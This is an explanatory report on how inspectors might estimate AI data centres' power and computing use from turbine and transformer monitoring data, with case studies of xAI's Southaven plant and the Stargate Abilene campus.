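Comparing similar sensors also helps distinguish a faulty sensor from a real fault. The patent lists more than twenty temperature sensors in the exhaust alone, so a single faulty one stands out from its neighbours. A real fault tends to affect several readings. GE Vernova's *Deviation Caught* (2025) describes a case at an American power plant in which one vibration sensor's reading rose above its normal range and many of the turbine's other vibration readings were abnormal too.

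Mitsubishi's engineers use a statistical version of the same idea. Hirasaki, Endo and Endo (2019) explain in *MHPS-TOMONI* that the company's software combines many signals into one number, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings is from the usual pattern. High fuel flow and low output are each normal alone, but the combination is not, so the distance would be large even if neither reading had set off an alarm.

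These checks would catch an operator who altered only the megawatt figure, because it would contradict the other readings, as a broken meter's would. A more careful operator could record every signal on a day when the turbine was producing 20 megawatts and play the recording back while it produced 50. Those readings would agree with one another because they came from a working turbine. To expose the replay, the inspector would need evidence from outside the recording, such as the weather on the day of the replay or the gas supplier's meter.

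GE has studied deliberate falsification, but in a separate research programme with funding from the US Department of Energy. GE Global Research's *Cyber-Attack Detection and Accommodation* (2018) presented this work as a new layer of defence based on the physics of the equipment, when many commercial products concentrated on keeping attackers out. GE (2019) announced that the resulting system, Digital Ghost, had detected, located and neutralised a cyberattack on a real gas turbine at its test stand in Greenville, South Carolina.

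Holzhauer (2020), in *Physical Domain Approaches to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks Associated with Control Systems*, reports that the test team chose three critical sensors on a 9HA.02, a turbine of more than 500 megawatts, and added false amounts to their signals. GE still planned to try the system on a turbine in service.

The test succeeded, but it is weak evidence that GE could catch a dishonest operator. The simulated attacker had corrupted only three sensors, so the system could compare them with accurate readings from the rest of the machine. A real turbine's operator has access to every sensor, the control system and the room with the on-site monitor. Fault monitoring also relies on the customer wanting GE to have accurate data. Customers usually do when the purpose is to prevent a breakdown, but they may not when the same data could prove a violation.

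### Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power and Solar Turbines

Other makers collect similar data, though some look at it less often. According to an older article in Modern Power Systems, Siemens centres in Orlando and in Erlangen, Germany, supported about 150 gas turbines under long-term contracts, which could work only if Siemens received reliable operating data.

Siemens Energy offers remote diagnostics for a range of machines, including industrial gas turbines, according to its *Medium Industrial Gas Turbine*. Its *On-Site maintenance suited for your needs* promises that an assigned engineer will check a customer's operating units every day. Its *Remote Diagnostic Service for turbo compressors* says that a computer at the site saves the compressor data and transfers it at regular intervals, and that engineers evaluate it once a day during business hours. If Siemens Energy treats gas turbines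 the same way, its staff might not notice an unexpected start on a Friday evening until Monday, although the record would still show when it happened.

Mitsubishi's remote monitoring began in 1999 and covered about 150 power facilities by 2019, as Hirasaki and colleagues report. Its equipment normally sends data only outwards, but also permits limited communication into the plant through a serial cable. According to Mitsubishi Power's *TOMONI HUB*, staff in Takasago also operate one of the company's power stations, T-Point 2, remotely.

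For smaller turbines, Mitsubishi Power Aero's *Remote Monitoring and Diagnostic Reporting for FT8® and FT4000® Gas Turbine Packages* (2022) specifies one reading per second, and 100 per second when recording a trip. These rates are ample for measuring load. Customers can choose immediate or periodic review by Mitsubishi's engineers, so the same data from two identical turbines could get quite different amounts of attention. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary that makes smaller industrial machines, sells remote monitoring under the name InSight.

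As with service records, a competitor of the turbine's maker may hold the monitoring data. GE monitors some Siemens and Westinghouse turbines, and Kellner also lists Alstom and Mitsubishi machines. Hanwha Power's *Intelligent Data* advertises round-the-clock monitoring of gas turbines from Jupiter, Florida, and other centres abroad, in competition with the makers. Some large power companies also have their own monitoring centres. An inspector would therefore first have to ask the operator where its data goes.

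### What the Atlanta engineers can't see

The Atlanta centre probably doesn't monitor most of GE Vernova's gas turbines. The 2,500 that Eggart mentioned would be a little over a third of the roughly 7,000 installed. That is more than the number under long-term service agreements, so some owners seem to have monitoring without one. The comparison isn't exact, because the counts come from different years and the monitored group includes a few machines by other makers.

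New turbines may be more likely to be connected to remote monitoring. GE (1999) offered free monitoring during the warranty period to buyers of aeroderivative turbines with its low-emission combustion system, and its engineers watched the data from the first start-up. The on-site monitor could track up to 1,000 values per turbine, including whether each piece of equipment was on or off. If turbine makers offer AI companies similar terms, the makers could learn of a new power plant's start-up the same day. A company trying to keep its facility secret would presumably decline the offer.

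Owners can also cut an existing connection. One participant in bicycle Mechanic's thread recalled a plant that had disconnected its on-site monitor because of company security policy. Governments may also forbid sending data abroad, as Russia and Lithuania have done. When readings stop arriving, GE can't tell from that alone whether the operator has a security concern, an internet fault or something to hide.

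The centre may be able to recover some of the missing information later. The monitors GE described in 1999 kept the last month of data on site, so a short internet failure might not leave a gap. If the operator had unplugged the monitor from the control system, there would be no readings to recover, but the control system's own counters would have kept running. If the count of fired hours was 6,000 when the data stopped and 6,700 when it resumed 30 days later, the turbine ran for 700 of the 720 hours in between. The count wouldn't show the load during that time, and it would prove nothing if the operator had tampered with it or never reconnected the monitor.

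Even a perfect connection shows only the power leaving the generator. An inspector would need meters on the cables beyond the generator to separate the data hall's share from the power that goes to cooling or to the grid. Those meters usually belong to the operator or the utility.

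## Transformer monitoring at a site supplied by the grid

GE's engineers in Atlanta can follow a data centre's power supply only if the data centre runs on turbines they monitor. At a site that relies on the grid, live readings from the transformers would show roughly how much power the site was using. Manufacturers sell equipment to collect these readings, but mostly to the transformers' owners for their own use.

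### What a Sensformer measures

Siemens, whose transformer business is now part of Siemens Energy, launched a connected transformer called the Sensformer in 2018. According to T&D World's *Digital transformer program merges physics and information*, every unit would report its oil level, the temperature of the oil at the top of the tank, the current in its low-voltage winding and its GPS position. The position would show when the transformer had reached the site, if its electronics were on.

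Sherekar and Pandya (2023), in *Sensformer*, describe a box in the transformer's control cabinet that collects readings and sends them to a cloud platform over a mobile network or a cable. The readings include the load and the temperatures of the windings, oil, coolers and surrounding air. Siemens Energy's *Transformers digitalization* (2026) also lists the running time of the cooling fans and pumps, and three available levels of gas analysis: hydrogen alone, four gases plus moisture, or eight gases plus moisture.

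An inspector would mainly want the current. For a three-phase transformer:

power carried = √3 × voltage × current

If the transformer's low-voltage side carries 1,225 amperes at 34,500 volts, the load is about 73 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit in which makers rate transformers. The power in megawatts is slightly lower, because current and voltage are rarely exactly in phase. At a power factor of 0.95, which is plausible for a data centre, a load of 73 MVA is about 69 megawatts.

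Gas readings are poor evidence of load. Overheated paper insulation releases carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide into the oil, while electrical arcing produces hydrogen and acetylene (McGrail 2018, *Dissolved Gas Analysis for transformer health management*). A healthy transformer can carry a heavy load and produce little of these gases. McGrail describes a new 900 MVA transformer in the southern United States that began producing gas within hours of its first use. An inspector could have identified the day it started from its gas record, but only because the transformer was defective.

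### Estimating the load from the oil temperature

If an inspector has no reading of the electrical current, or suspects that somebody has altered it, oil temperature offers another way to estimate the load. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a guide to how hot transformers get under load, IEC 60076-7, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Power Transformers Part 7 Loading Guide for Oil-Immersed Power Transformers* (2009) reproduces the 2005 edition in full. IEC (2018) revised the guide's thermal models and made them more general.

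A transformer turns some of the power it carries into heat. Its steel core wastes a nearly constant amount whenever the transformer is connected, and its windings waste an amount that grows with the square of the current. Once the load has been steady for several hours, the 2005 edition gives:

oil temperature rise = rated rise × ((1 + R·K²) ÷ (1 + R))^x

- The *oil temperature rise* is how much hotter the oil at the top of the tank is than the surrounding air.
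- The *rated rise* is the same difference when the transformer carries its full rated load.
- *K* is the load factor, the current divided by the rated current.
- *R* is the heat lost because of the load at rated current, divided by the heat lost at no load.
- *x* is an exponent that depends on the cooling. The guide suggests 0.8 where the oil circulates naturally and 1.0 where pumps move it.

The fraction in brackets is the heat the transformer is producing now as a share of the heat it produces at full load.

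For example, a 100 MVA transformer might have R = 6, x = 0.8 and a rated rise of 45°C. If the air is at 20°C and the oil is at 50°C, the rise is 30°C, or 0.667 of the rated rise. Raising 0.667 to the power 1 ÷ 0.8 gives 0.602, so the transformer is producing about 60% of its full-load heat. Then 1 + 6K² = 0.602 × 7 = 4.22, which makes K² about 0.536 and K about 0.73, so the transformer is carrying about 73 MVA.

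The same formula gives the oil temperature at other loads:

| Load, MVA | Oil temperature above the air, °C |
|---|---|
| 0 (connected) | 9.5 |
| 20 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 16.3 |
| 60 | 23.8 |
| 80 | 33.5 |
| 100 | 45.0 |

The first 20 MVA of load warms the oil by less than 2°C, while the last 20 MVA warms it by more than 11°C. Oil temperature is therefore a bad way to check that a site has shut down, because a data centre drawing nearly 20 megawatts would look almost the same as one drawing nothing. It is better evidence of whether a site is near its maximum. A tank that stays at air temperature suggests that the transformer is disconnected, since the core would otherwise warm the oil even without load.

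### How far off the estimate can be

The formula needs the right rated rise, which varies between transformers. *Technical note on calibration of IEC60076-7 model performance* (Elders, 2015) describes a test of the guide on a small transformer at a British substation. The utility moved extra load onto the transformer for three and a half days, bringing the total to as much as 121% of its rating. A rated rise of 44.3°C best fitted the measurements, compared with the guide's example value of 52°C. In the 100 MVA case above, a measured rise of 30°C would imply a load of 74 MVA with the fitted value and 65 MVA with the guide's. Makers measure such values in factory tests, so they could improve an inspector's estimate without receiving live data.

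Changing load causes larger errors because a big tank of oil warms and cools slowly. With the guide's values for a transformer without fans, the oil takes about 105 minutes to complete 63% of a change in temperature. If the load on the example transformer jumped from 73 to 100 MVA, the load estimated from the oil temperature an hour later would be only about 86 MVA. If a data centre at full load shut down for ten minutes, the oil would cool by about 3°C. Measuring the current would show both events immediately. The oil temperature reflects something closer to the average load over the past few hours, so it could not reveal the rapid swings in power that some AI training causes.

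The guide includes a test on a 250 MVA transformer that shows how misleading the oil temperature can be after a heavy load. The testers ran the transformer at 150% of its rated current for over two hours and then at 30% for three and a half hours. By then the calculated oil temperature was about 35°C, but the thermometer read 47°C. An inspector who put 47°C into the steady-state formula would have estimated a load of 69% when the actual load was 30%.

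The inspector would also need the fan readings, because the same rise in oil temperature corresponds to a smaller load when the fans are off. Suppose the example transformer can carry 100 MVA with its fans running but only 60 MVA without them, and its oil temperature rises by 45°C at either limit. R falls to about 2.2 at the lower rating, because losses in the windings shrink with the square of the current. A 30°C rise then indicates a load of about 39 MVA with the fans off, compared with 73 MVA with them on.

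Weather is harder to correct for. When the air cools quickly in the evening, the oil takes hours to cool too, so the temperature difference between them grows even though the load hasn't changed. For small transformers, the guide leaves out wind, sunshine and rain on the grounds that they are too unpredictable.

Sensors also add errors. Elders found jumps of up to 11°C between readings ten minutes apart, which the transformer's load could not explain. The likely causes were a measurement fault or a change in the flow of oil past the sensor. Elders recommended a safety margin of 8.5°C for utilities that use the model to set temperature limits. An error of up to that size in either direction would put the example transformer's load anywhere between 54 and 89 MVA.

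Makers can improve on the simple formula by using design data. Sherekar and Pandya report that Siemens Energy's digital twin, which models the oil flow and every winding, matched the measured oil temperature of one medium-sized transformer more closely than the IEC model did. But an inspector could still detect a large false report of load with the simple formula. If an operator reported a steady 40 MVA, the oil should be about 16°C warmer than the air. If it stayed 30°C warmer for a week, the inspector would have good reason to examine the current sensor.

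### Who receives the readings

A Sensformer sends its readings to the cloud platform, and the transformer's operator sees them in a web browser or a mobile app. The operator also receives the warnings, whereas GE's own technicians in Atlanta work through the alerts from its equipment. Siemens Energy could presumably retrieve a transformer's load history from the platform, which keeps each customer's data separate. An owner can instead process the data at the site and restrict access to its internal network, in which case Siemens Energy might receive nothing.

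Its competitors offer similar choices. Hitachi Energy sells a monitoring system that accepts sensors from various makers, and it sells remote services separately. *World's first digitally integrated power transformer*, about the ABB business that later became Hitachi Energy, promised operators full control over the data. ABB's standard digital transformer monitored temperature electronically, and the fuller packages added connectivity.

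Some customers pay for outside experts to review their readings. ABB's *Transformer Condition Monitoring* describes a service in which its staff check anomalies and remove false alarms. The service works on any transformer, so the company that holds the data may not have built the transformer.

A large utility can monitor its transformers without the maker's help. *Southern California Edison's business case for transformer online monitoring* (Skog and Klempner, 2022) describes a programme that began in 2006 to put monitors on all 285 of the utility's large substation transformers. Software from another company, Delta X Research, receives the data and emails the utility's own specialists when gas levels look bad. The utility expects the monitors to catch, among other things, faults that the maker's warranty should cover, which gives it a reason to keep its own records. The monitors track gases,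 moisture and the condition of the bushings, so an inspector couldn't read the load from them even with full access.

### How many transformers have monitors

There seems to be no public count of large transformers that have online monitoring, or of those that send readings to their makers. Siemens Energy (2021) stated that all its transmission products had included connectivity by default since 2018. Siemens Energy's undated announcement *Siemens delivers 500th Sensformer for Brazilian customer ISA CTEEP* gives some idea of the early scale. Five hundred is a modest number, given that a single Californian utility has 285 large transformers. The figure also counts deliveries, and some owners may never have turned the connection on.

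Many older transformers have only occasional laboratory tests. Hopkins (2026), in *Real-time continuous monitoring*, writes that industry standards typically recommend taking an oil sample every 12 to 24 months. GE Vernova's *New Era Transformer Fleet Management* says that many utilities use only yearly samples. Both promote monitoring, so they have an interest in making existing practice sound inadequate, but McGrail also calls sampling once or more a year standard. A yearly sample can reveal a developing fault but would be almost useless for finding out when a data centre started up.

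The share of transformers with monitors is probably rising. Hopkins describes a Caribbean utility with more than 3 million customers that plans to start with about 80 critical transformers and may later add hundreds more. McGrail says monitoring equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, while Skog and Klempner put a transformer's nominal life at 30 to 40. An owner who wants readings for the transformer's whole life would therefore have to replace the monitor at least once.

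### Why makers learn less than they do about turbines

Transformers need far less maintenance than turbines, so their makers have fewer reasons to visit. The makers also don't charge by the running hour, so they have no commercial need to know how heavily a transformer is loaded.

In the Caribbean case, a sensor from another company, H2scan, detected a rapid rise in hydrogen in a 12-year-old transformer in May 2024. After a laboratory confirmed the reading, the utility switched the transformer off and asked the manufacturer to inspect the damage. The utility would have had no such reason to contact the manufacturer if the transformer had stayed healthy.

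The transformer often belongs to a utility rather than the data centre, so its readings may cover many other customers. In March 2025 a transformer at National Grid's North Hyde substation in west London caught fire and cut the supply to Heathrow Airport. Transport and Energy's *Moisture in substation bushing caused Heathrow outage* (2025) reported that three data centres also lost power. A review by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, counted 66,919 homes and businesses among the customers affected. Load readings from that transformer would have covered a whole district, and no manufacturer could have isolated one data centre's share. The review found that moisture in a bushing probably caused the fire. Oil samples had pointed to the moisture in July 2018, but National Grid did not take adequate action.

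Technology companies have begun to buy very large transformers themselves. In September 2026 the South Korean maker Hyosung Heavy Industries announced contracts worth about $287 million with two major American technology companies, according to Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026). The transformers, rated at 765,000 and 345,000 volts, will go to new AI data centres in the northern and southern United States. The article doesn't mention monitoring or a service contract, so the orders are evidence of little beyond the purchase itself.

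Orders like these could still make a manufacturer's readings more useful. A transformer that serves a single campus measures the load of that campus alone, and a technology company that owns the transformer can show an inspector the data without asking a utility. The utility's meter would normally measure the same power more accurately, but the transformer's readings would be a second record that anyone falsifying the meter data would also have to change.

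Fitting sensors after delivery is fairly easy. The Caribbean utility's hydrogen sensor took less than two hours to install while the transformer was running, and Siemens Energy adapts its Sensformer system to other makers' transformers. Getting permission to send the readings out is harder. The owner has to agree, and sometimes a government does too. Russia's restrictions on foreign makers' remote access, for example, cover transformers as well as turbines.

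## Data centres that run their own gas turbines

A data centre with its own gas turbines should be the easiest kind of AI facility for a turbine maker to report on, because the turbines stand close to the building and supply most of their power to it. Two of the largest AI campuses in the United States have had such plants since 2025 or early 2026: xAI's at Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, and Stargate's at Abilene, Texas. Public records identify most of the machines at both sites but contain much less about who maintains them. It is unclear whether any of the machines send readings to their makers.

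### xAI's turbines in Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, built the Southaven plant to power its Colossus 2 data centre. It told the state's environmental regulator about its plans in July 2025. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) treated the turbines as "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would leave within twelve months. xAI went ahead without an air permit, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) gives only one side of the dispute, but it draws on emails between xAI's consultant and the regulator. It lists 27 turbines:

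| Model | Number | Megawatts each | Total megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-130 (Solar Turbines) | 14 | 13 | 182 |
| TM2500, sixth generation (GE Vernova) | 4 | 22 | 88 |
| TM2500, seventh and eighth generations (GE Vernova) | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| M35 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 27 | | 495 |

The capacity of these machines is uncertain. In September 2025 the consultant put the first 18 turbines at 400.5 megawatts. With the ratings in the complaint, the total would be between 354 and 360 megawatts, depending on which of the TM2500s arrived first. The difference may come from the ratings used, since the consultant's total is exactly what the turbines would produce at 16.5 megawatts for an SMT-130, 25 for a TM2500 and 35 for the M35. The makers could settle this from the serial numbers.

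The first three turbines arrived on 1 August 2025. Aerial photographs showed 18 at the end of October and at least 27 in early January. The regulator counted another 19 arrivals between 25 March and 2 May 2026 (Canary Media, *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*). In July the regulator's emails showed 59 unpermitted turbines, twice as many as xAI had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By the end of that month the company had agreed to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

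An inspector relying on the operator's count would therefore have missed about half the turbines. Makers with live connections to their turbines could have given a more accurate count, but each would have seen only its own machines. GE Vernova, for example, has no obvious way of knowing how many Solar Turbines units are at the same site.

On 31 October 2025 a photographer in a small aircraft used a thermal camera, with no help from any manufacturer, to record heat from at least nine of the plant's 18 turbines, five SMT-130s and four TM2500s. If only those nine were running, they were producing at most 165 megawatts by the complaint's ratings, less than half of the installed capacity. Five days later the consultant told the regulator that all the Solar and TM2500 units were "operating". The consultant may have meant that they were in service, not that all were running at once, or more may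 have started in the meantime. The turbines' records of starts and output would show which explanation is right.

Permanent turbines are replacing the trailers. In March 2026 state regulators let xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech build a permanent plant with 41 turbines, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* (2026). Nguyen gives the plant's capacity as 1.2 gigawatts. In September, Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* still described dozens of temporary turbines powering the expansion.

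By November the site was also using eight jet engines converted into generators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. An inspector would probably learn more from the firm that converted the engines than from the original manufacturer, which sold them for use on aeroplanes, perhaps decades ago, and may not know that they are now in Mississippi. *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) carries a tag for ProEnergy, which may have done the conversion.

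### Who owns and repairs the rented turbines

The NAACP's complaint names MZX Tech as the plant's owner and operator. The owner of each turbine is harder to establish, because xAI rents much of its equipment from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company that also serves oil and gas wells.

Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with US regulators, describes a joint venture called Stateline Power. Solaris owns 50.1% of it, and MZX Tech, a subsidiary of xAI, owns 49.9%. Stateline buys generating equipment and rents it to MZX Tech. According to Solaris's annual report for 2025, the arrangement covers up to about 900 megawatts for an initial seven years. The same customer provided 96% of the revenue of Solaris's power business in 2024 and 88% in 2025, so it was already renting turbines before the joint venture began.

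Solaris doesn't own everything it rents out. Its power business spent $31.1 million on renting equipment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $8.7 million a year earlier. In March 2026 Solaris bought Genco, a company whose main assets were gas turbines on "dry" leases, under which the customer gets the machine without a crew. Part of the price settled existing dealings between the two companies, so Solaris may already have been renting turbines from Genco. A single turbine could thus involve a maker, an owner, a rental company, an operating subsidiary and an AI company, and the maker's order book might list only the owner.

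The leases give some evidence of whether the equipment is in service. Each Stateline lease starts when the equipment has been deployed and commissioned, and none had started by 31 March 2026. On that date Stateline had $449.5 million of equipment on its books. A purchase record would have shown most of that spending, while the absence of rental income showed that the equipment wasn't yet in regular service under those leases. When rent appears in a later filing, it will be good evidence that some of the turbines are ready to run. But the filings are only quarterly, and a tenant may owe rent on a turbine it has switched off.

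Solaris can also do much of the maintenance. It has a repair facility in Buffalo, Texas, and storage yards in Southaven and Memphis. In July 2026 it bought Global Energy Services Alliance, whose staff install, operate and repair several types of turbine, including the aeroderivative and industrial ones that data centres use. In the announcement, which Power Online published as *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Acquires Leading Global Provider Of Full Cycle Power Generation*, Solaris promises service for the whole life of a machine. The turbine's maker might then only sell Solaris spare parts.

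Musk has since paid an estimated $1 billion for APR Energy, a rental company that owns more than a gigawatt of trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines. *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* (Morales, 2026) reports that the deal had not been announced and came to light in a Federal Trade Commission document. If those turbines go to xAI's data centres, Musk's companies could own, run and repair them.

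A rental company needs to monitor its turbines to know when they are due for repair, and an inspector could use its data in the same way as the manufacturer's. At Stateline, though, the company under inspection would own almost half of the firm supplying the data. A manufacturer with its own connection to the turbines would be a more independent source. GE Vernova and Solar Turbines both sell such connections, but it is unclear whether xAI or its suppliers have bought them.

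### Stargate's turbines in Abilene

The Abilene campus has a simpler set of machines. The developer Crusoe is building it for OpenAI, and the cloud company Oracle leases it. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe installed five GE Vernova LM2500XPRESS turbines and a group of Titan 350s from Solar Turbines, with a combined capacity of 360 megawatts. The permit application covered ten turbines, an average of about 36 megawatts each. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the plant as operating and gives almost the same capacity.

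The operator's name is harder to establish. *Change of Name/Ownership* (2025), a form from the Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ, lists the new holder of an air permit as the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, with an address in Chicago. The association's general counsel gave a Crusoe email address. Someone searching the permits for OpenAI or Oracle could easily miss this one. The holder of an air permit also doesn't have to own the turbines.

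In Texas, the air permit is in practice the main state approval that can affect a private power plant of this kind, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL). Many developers use minor permits, which often go through quickly and without the public knowing, according to a former employee of the regulator cited in Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. A permit can identify the turbine models and their maximum output, but it doesn't show when the turbines run.

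Abilene also shows how a turbine record could mislead an inspector about when a data centre opened. The first 200 megawatts of the campus started up in September 2025, about four months before Crusoe finished the turbine plant in January 2026. Some of the turbines may have run before the plant was finished, and the campus is also connected to the Texas grid. An inspector who used the start of the completed plant to date the opening would have dated it too late.

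Later, an observer could make the opposite mistake and assume that the chips had stopped because the turbines had. The permit application described in Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* calls the turbines "primary and backup power". Crusoe has said that the campus will draw mainly on the grid, and Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup once the full grid connection is ready. If GE Vernova then saw its turbines stop, the campus would most likely have switched to grid power and kept its chips running as before.

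It is unclear who maintains the Abilene turbines or whether they are monitored remotely. There is better reason to expect remote monitoring here than in Southaven, because Crusoe ordered new LM2500XPRESS units directly from GE Vernova. These are aeroderivative turbines, and GE has in the past offered free monitoring of some new aeroderivative models during the warranty period.

Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, totalling nearly a gigawatt, and hasn't disclosed where 24 of them will go. Cleanview thinks that most or all could be for Abilene, because the total is close to the campus's planned 1.2 gigawatts. Global Energy Monitor lists a second plant of 1,398 megawatts there, still at the pre-construction stage. GE Vernova may already know where the turbines are going, and would presumably have to know by the time its engineers helped to start them.

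### Packagers and fuel cells

Not every turbine order names a data centre developer, as Crusoe's does. In July 2026 Baker Hughes, an energy equipment company, announced an order from Dynamis Power Solutions for 76 NovaLT16 gas turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Dynamis is a *packager*, a company that buys turbines, gearboxes, generators and controls and assembles them into mobile power units to supply to others. Power Online's *Dynamis Power Solutions Awards Baker Hughes Major Power Generation Order* gives the destinations only as "a wide range of data center projects and oil & gas applications".

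Each turbine produces about 17 megawatts, so a data centre that needed 190 megawatts would take 11 or 12 of them. Baker Hughes's sales records would list all 76 turbines under Dynamis, and an inspector couldn't tell from them whether the turbines were going to six data centres or none. Dynamis, as the packager, would know where it first sent each unit but might not know where it went later. The units are mobile, so one could move from an oil field to an AI campus within three months.

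Remote monitoring could fill part of this gap. If Baker Hughes monitored the turbines remotely, it could report, for example, that turbine number 43 had been running at 80% load since Tuesday. It might still need to ask Dynamis or the customer where that turbine was, unless the unit also sent its position. An inspector should therefore ask the packager for the serial numbers at a site first, and then ask the maker about those turbines.

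Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it to turn a turbine. The data centre company Equinix has worked with the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy for about a decade and now has more than 100 megawatts of fuel cells, according to POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026). A fuel cell has no fired hours, no turbine blades to inspect and no exhaust temperature of the sort GE's engineers use to check a turbine's output, so an inspector would have to ask for the electrical output or the amount of gas used. Equinix also rents space to many customers, so even a perfect record of its fuel cells would not separate AI from ordinary business computing.

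### From turbine output to computing

Suppose that an inspector does get turbine readings from a campus with seven 35-megawatt turbines, about the size of those at Abilene. All seven are running at 80% of their capacity:

7 × 35 × 0.80 = 196 megawatts

The power plant uses some of its output to run its own pumps, fans and controls. If that takes 2%, about 192 megawatts reach the data centre.

The data centre then needs power for cooling, lighting and losses in its electrical equipment as well as for its computers. Engineers describe this overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

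PUE = total facility power ÷ power used by the computing equipment

At a PUE of 1.2, the computing equipment gets 192 ÷ 1.2 = 160 megawatts. PUE varies between sites and with the weather. At 1.1 the equipment would get 175 megawatts, and at 1.4 it would get 137, so an inspector should ask the operator for the site's own figure and the evidence behind it.

The last step is to convert the computing power into *accelerators*, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Each one needs power for itself and for its share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking around it. At 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, 160 megawatts would supply about 107,000 of them, and at 2 kilowatts it would supply 80,000. The inspector could use chip purchase records to decide which model to assume. These estimates assume every accelerator is running at full power, and a site with more chips running below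 full power could draw the same 160 megawatts.

The Southaven photographs show how much an estimate of computing depends on whether it starts from the turbines' output or their capacity. If the first 18 turbines had 360 megawatts of capacity, the highest total at the complaint's ratings, that would correspond to 294 megawatts of computing with the same 2% and the same PUE. If only the nine warm turbines were running, they could have powered at most 135 megawatts of computing. Counting turbines will usually overestimate the computing, because owners keep spares so that one can stop for repairs without shutting down the data centre, and a new site may have turbines installed before its chips arrive.

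### Grid power, batteries and sales of electricity

The conversion above assumes that the turbines supply the data centre and nothing else does. The full calculation is:

facility power = turbine output − power plant's own use + grid purchases − grid sales + battery discharge − battery charging

A turbine maker can see only the first term, and perhaps the second. Suppose the inspector knows about 192 megawatts of consumption, but not about another 50 that the campus buys from the grid. At a PUE of 1.2, the inspector would estimate that 160 megawatts go to computing, when the true figure is 202. That estimate is a fifth too low, a shortfall equal to about 28,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each.

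The same turbine readings are consistent with very different amounts of computing:

| What else is happening | Facility power, MW | Computing power, MW | Error in an estimate of 160 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 192 | 160 | None |
| Site buys 50 MW from the grid | 242 | 202 | 21% too low |
| Site sells 60 MW to the grid | 132 | 110 | 45% too high |
| Battery is discharging 40 MW | 232 | 193 | 17% too low |
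| Battery is charging at 40 MW | 152 | 127 | 26% too high |

Errors from batteries mostly cancel out. A battery that supplies 40 megawatts for two hours has to take that energy back later, plus a little more for losses, so the turbines' average output over a week would still be a fair guide to the site's average consumption. Grid purchases can go on indefinitely, which makes them a much bigger problem for an inspector enforcing a limit on computing.

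Some of these terms are easy to check. The Abilene application describes its turbines as "onsite only", which would rule out sales to the grid if the operator keeps to it. The utility's meter and the site's grid transformers would show any purchases. Both terms are zero at a site with no grid connection, though inspectors would need a site visit or aerial photographs to confirm that no power line had been added since the last check.

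A deliberate evader could also bring in generators from another manufacturer. If GE Vernova were reporting on five turbines, its readings wouldn't include power from trailer-mounted generators supplied by a rental company. At Southaven, xAI added 19 turbines in less than six weeks. The manufacturer's data would need to be paired with a regular count of everything at the site that can generate electricity.

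### Power swings from AI training

Turbine readings might give some clue about what a data centre is doing as well as how much power it uses. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause to exchange results. Their power use drops during each pause and jumps afterwards. On a large grid, the swings from one building are small compared with the total load. At an isolated site, the local turbines have to absorb the swings unless other equipment does.

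Load swings may have damaged gas turbines at Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre. According to a CNBC documentary summarised in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), the data centre's load damaged the turbines that xAI had leased to run it off the grid. The company then arranged a larger grid supply from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility, and kept gas generators and batteries as backup. The account is second-hand and doesn't give the size or speed of the swings, so it is weak evidence about the cause. If the load did damage the turbines, whoever repaired them would have had good reason to investigate the load. The control systems would also have counted any sudden stops, known as trips.

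To illustrate what turbine data could reveal, suppose the computing equipment at the seven-turbine campus draws 160 megawatts for eight seconds, drops to 100 for two, and repeats this all day. Each 60-megawatt drop would reduce the load on each turbine by nearly 9 megawatts, a quarter of its capacity.

A system that recorded output once a second, as Mitsubishi Power Aero's does, would show the pattern clearly, but the five-minute readings GE uses to check a turbine's efficiency would not. If each reading is a snapshot, about 58 of the 288 in a day would fall in a pause and look low, with no visible rhythm. If each is an average, all of them would look the same. Shaft speed is poor evidence of load on a large grid, but it might be useful at an isolated site, because when demand suddenly falls there, the turbine speeds up for a moment until its controls cut the fuel.

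A battery could remove the whole pattern. The average computing load in this example is 148 megawatts. To hold the turbines at that level, the battery would supply 12 megawatts for eight seconds and then absorb 48 for two:

12 × 8 = 48 × 2 = 96 megajoules, or about 27 kilowatt-hours

That is less energy than a typical electric car stores, but the battery must be able to absorb it at 48 megawatts. Any battery that powerful would have plenty of storage. Operators can also keep power use steady by having the chips do useless calculations during the pauses, which wastes energy but needs no extra equipment.

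Swings of this size could damage turbines, so an operator has a good commercial reason to smooth them even if it has nothing to hide. A smooth turbine record is therefore no evidence that a site isn't training a model. A strong, regular swing would be a reason to suspect training, but an inspector would want other evidence before accusing anyone, because some industrial machinery also draws power in pulses. If the site has a battery, the battery's records would be more informative than the turbine's, because it would charge and discharge in time with the chips' power draw.

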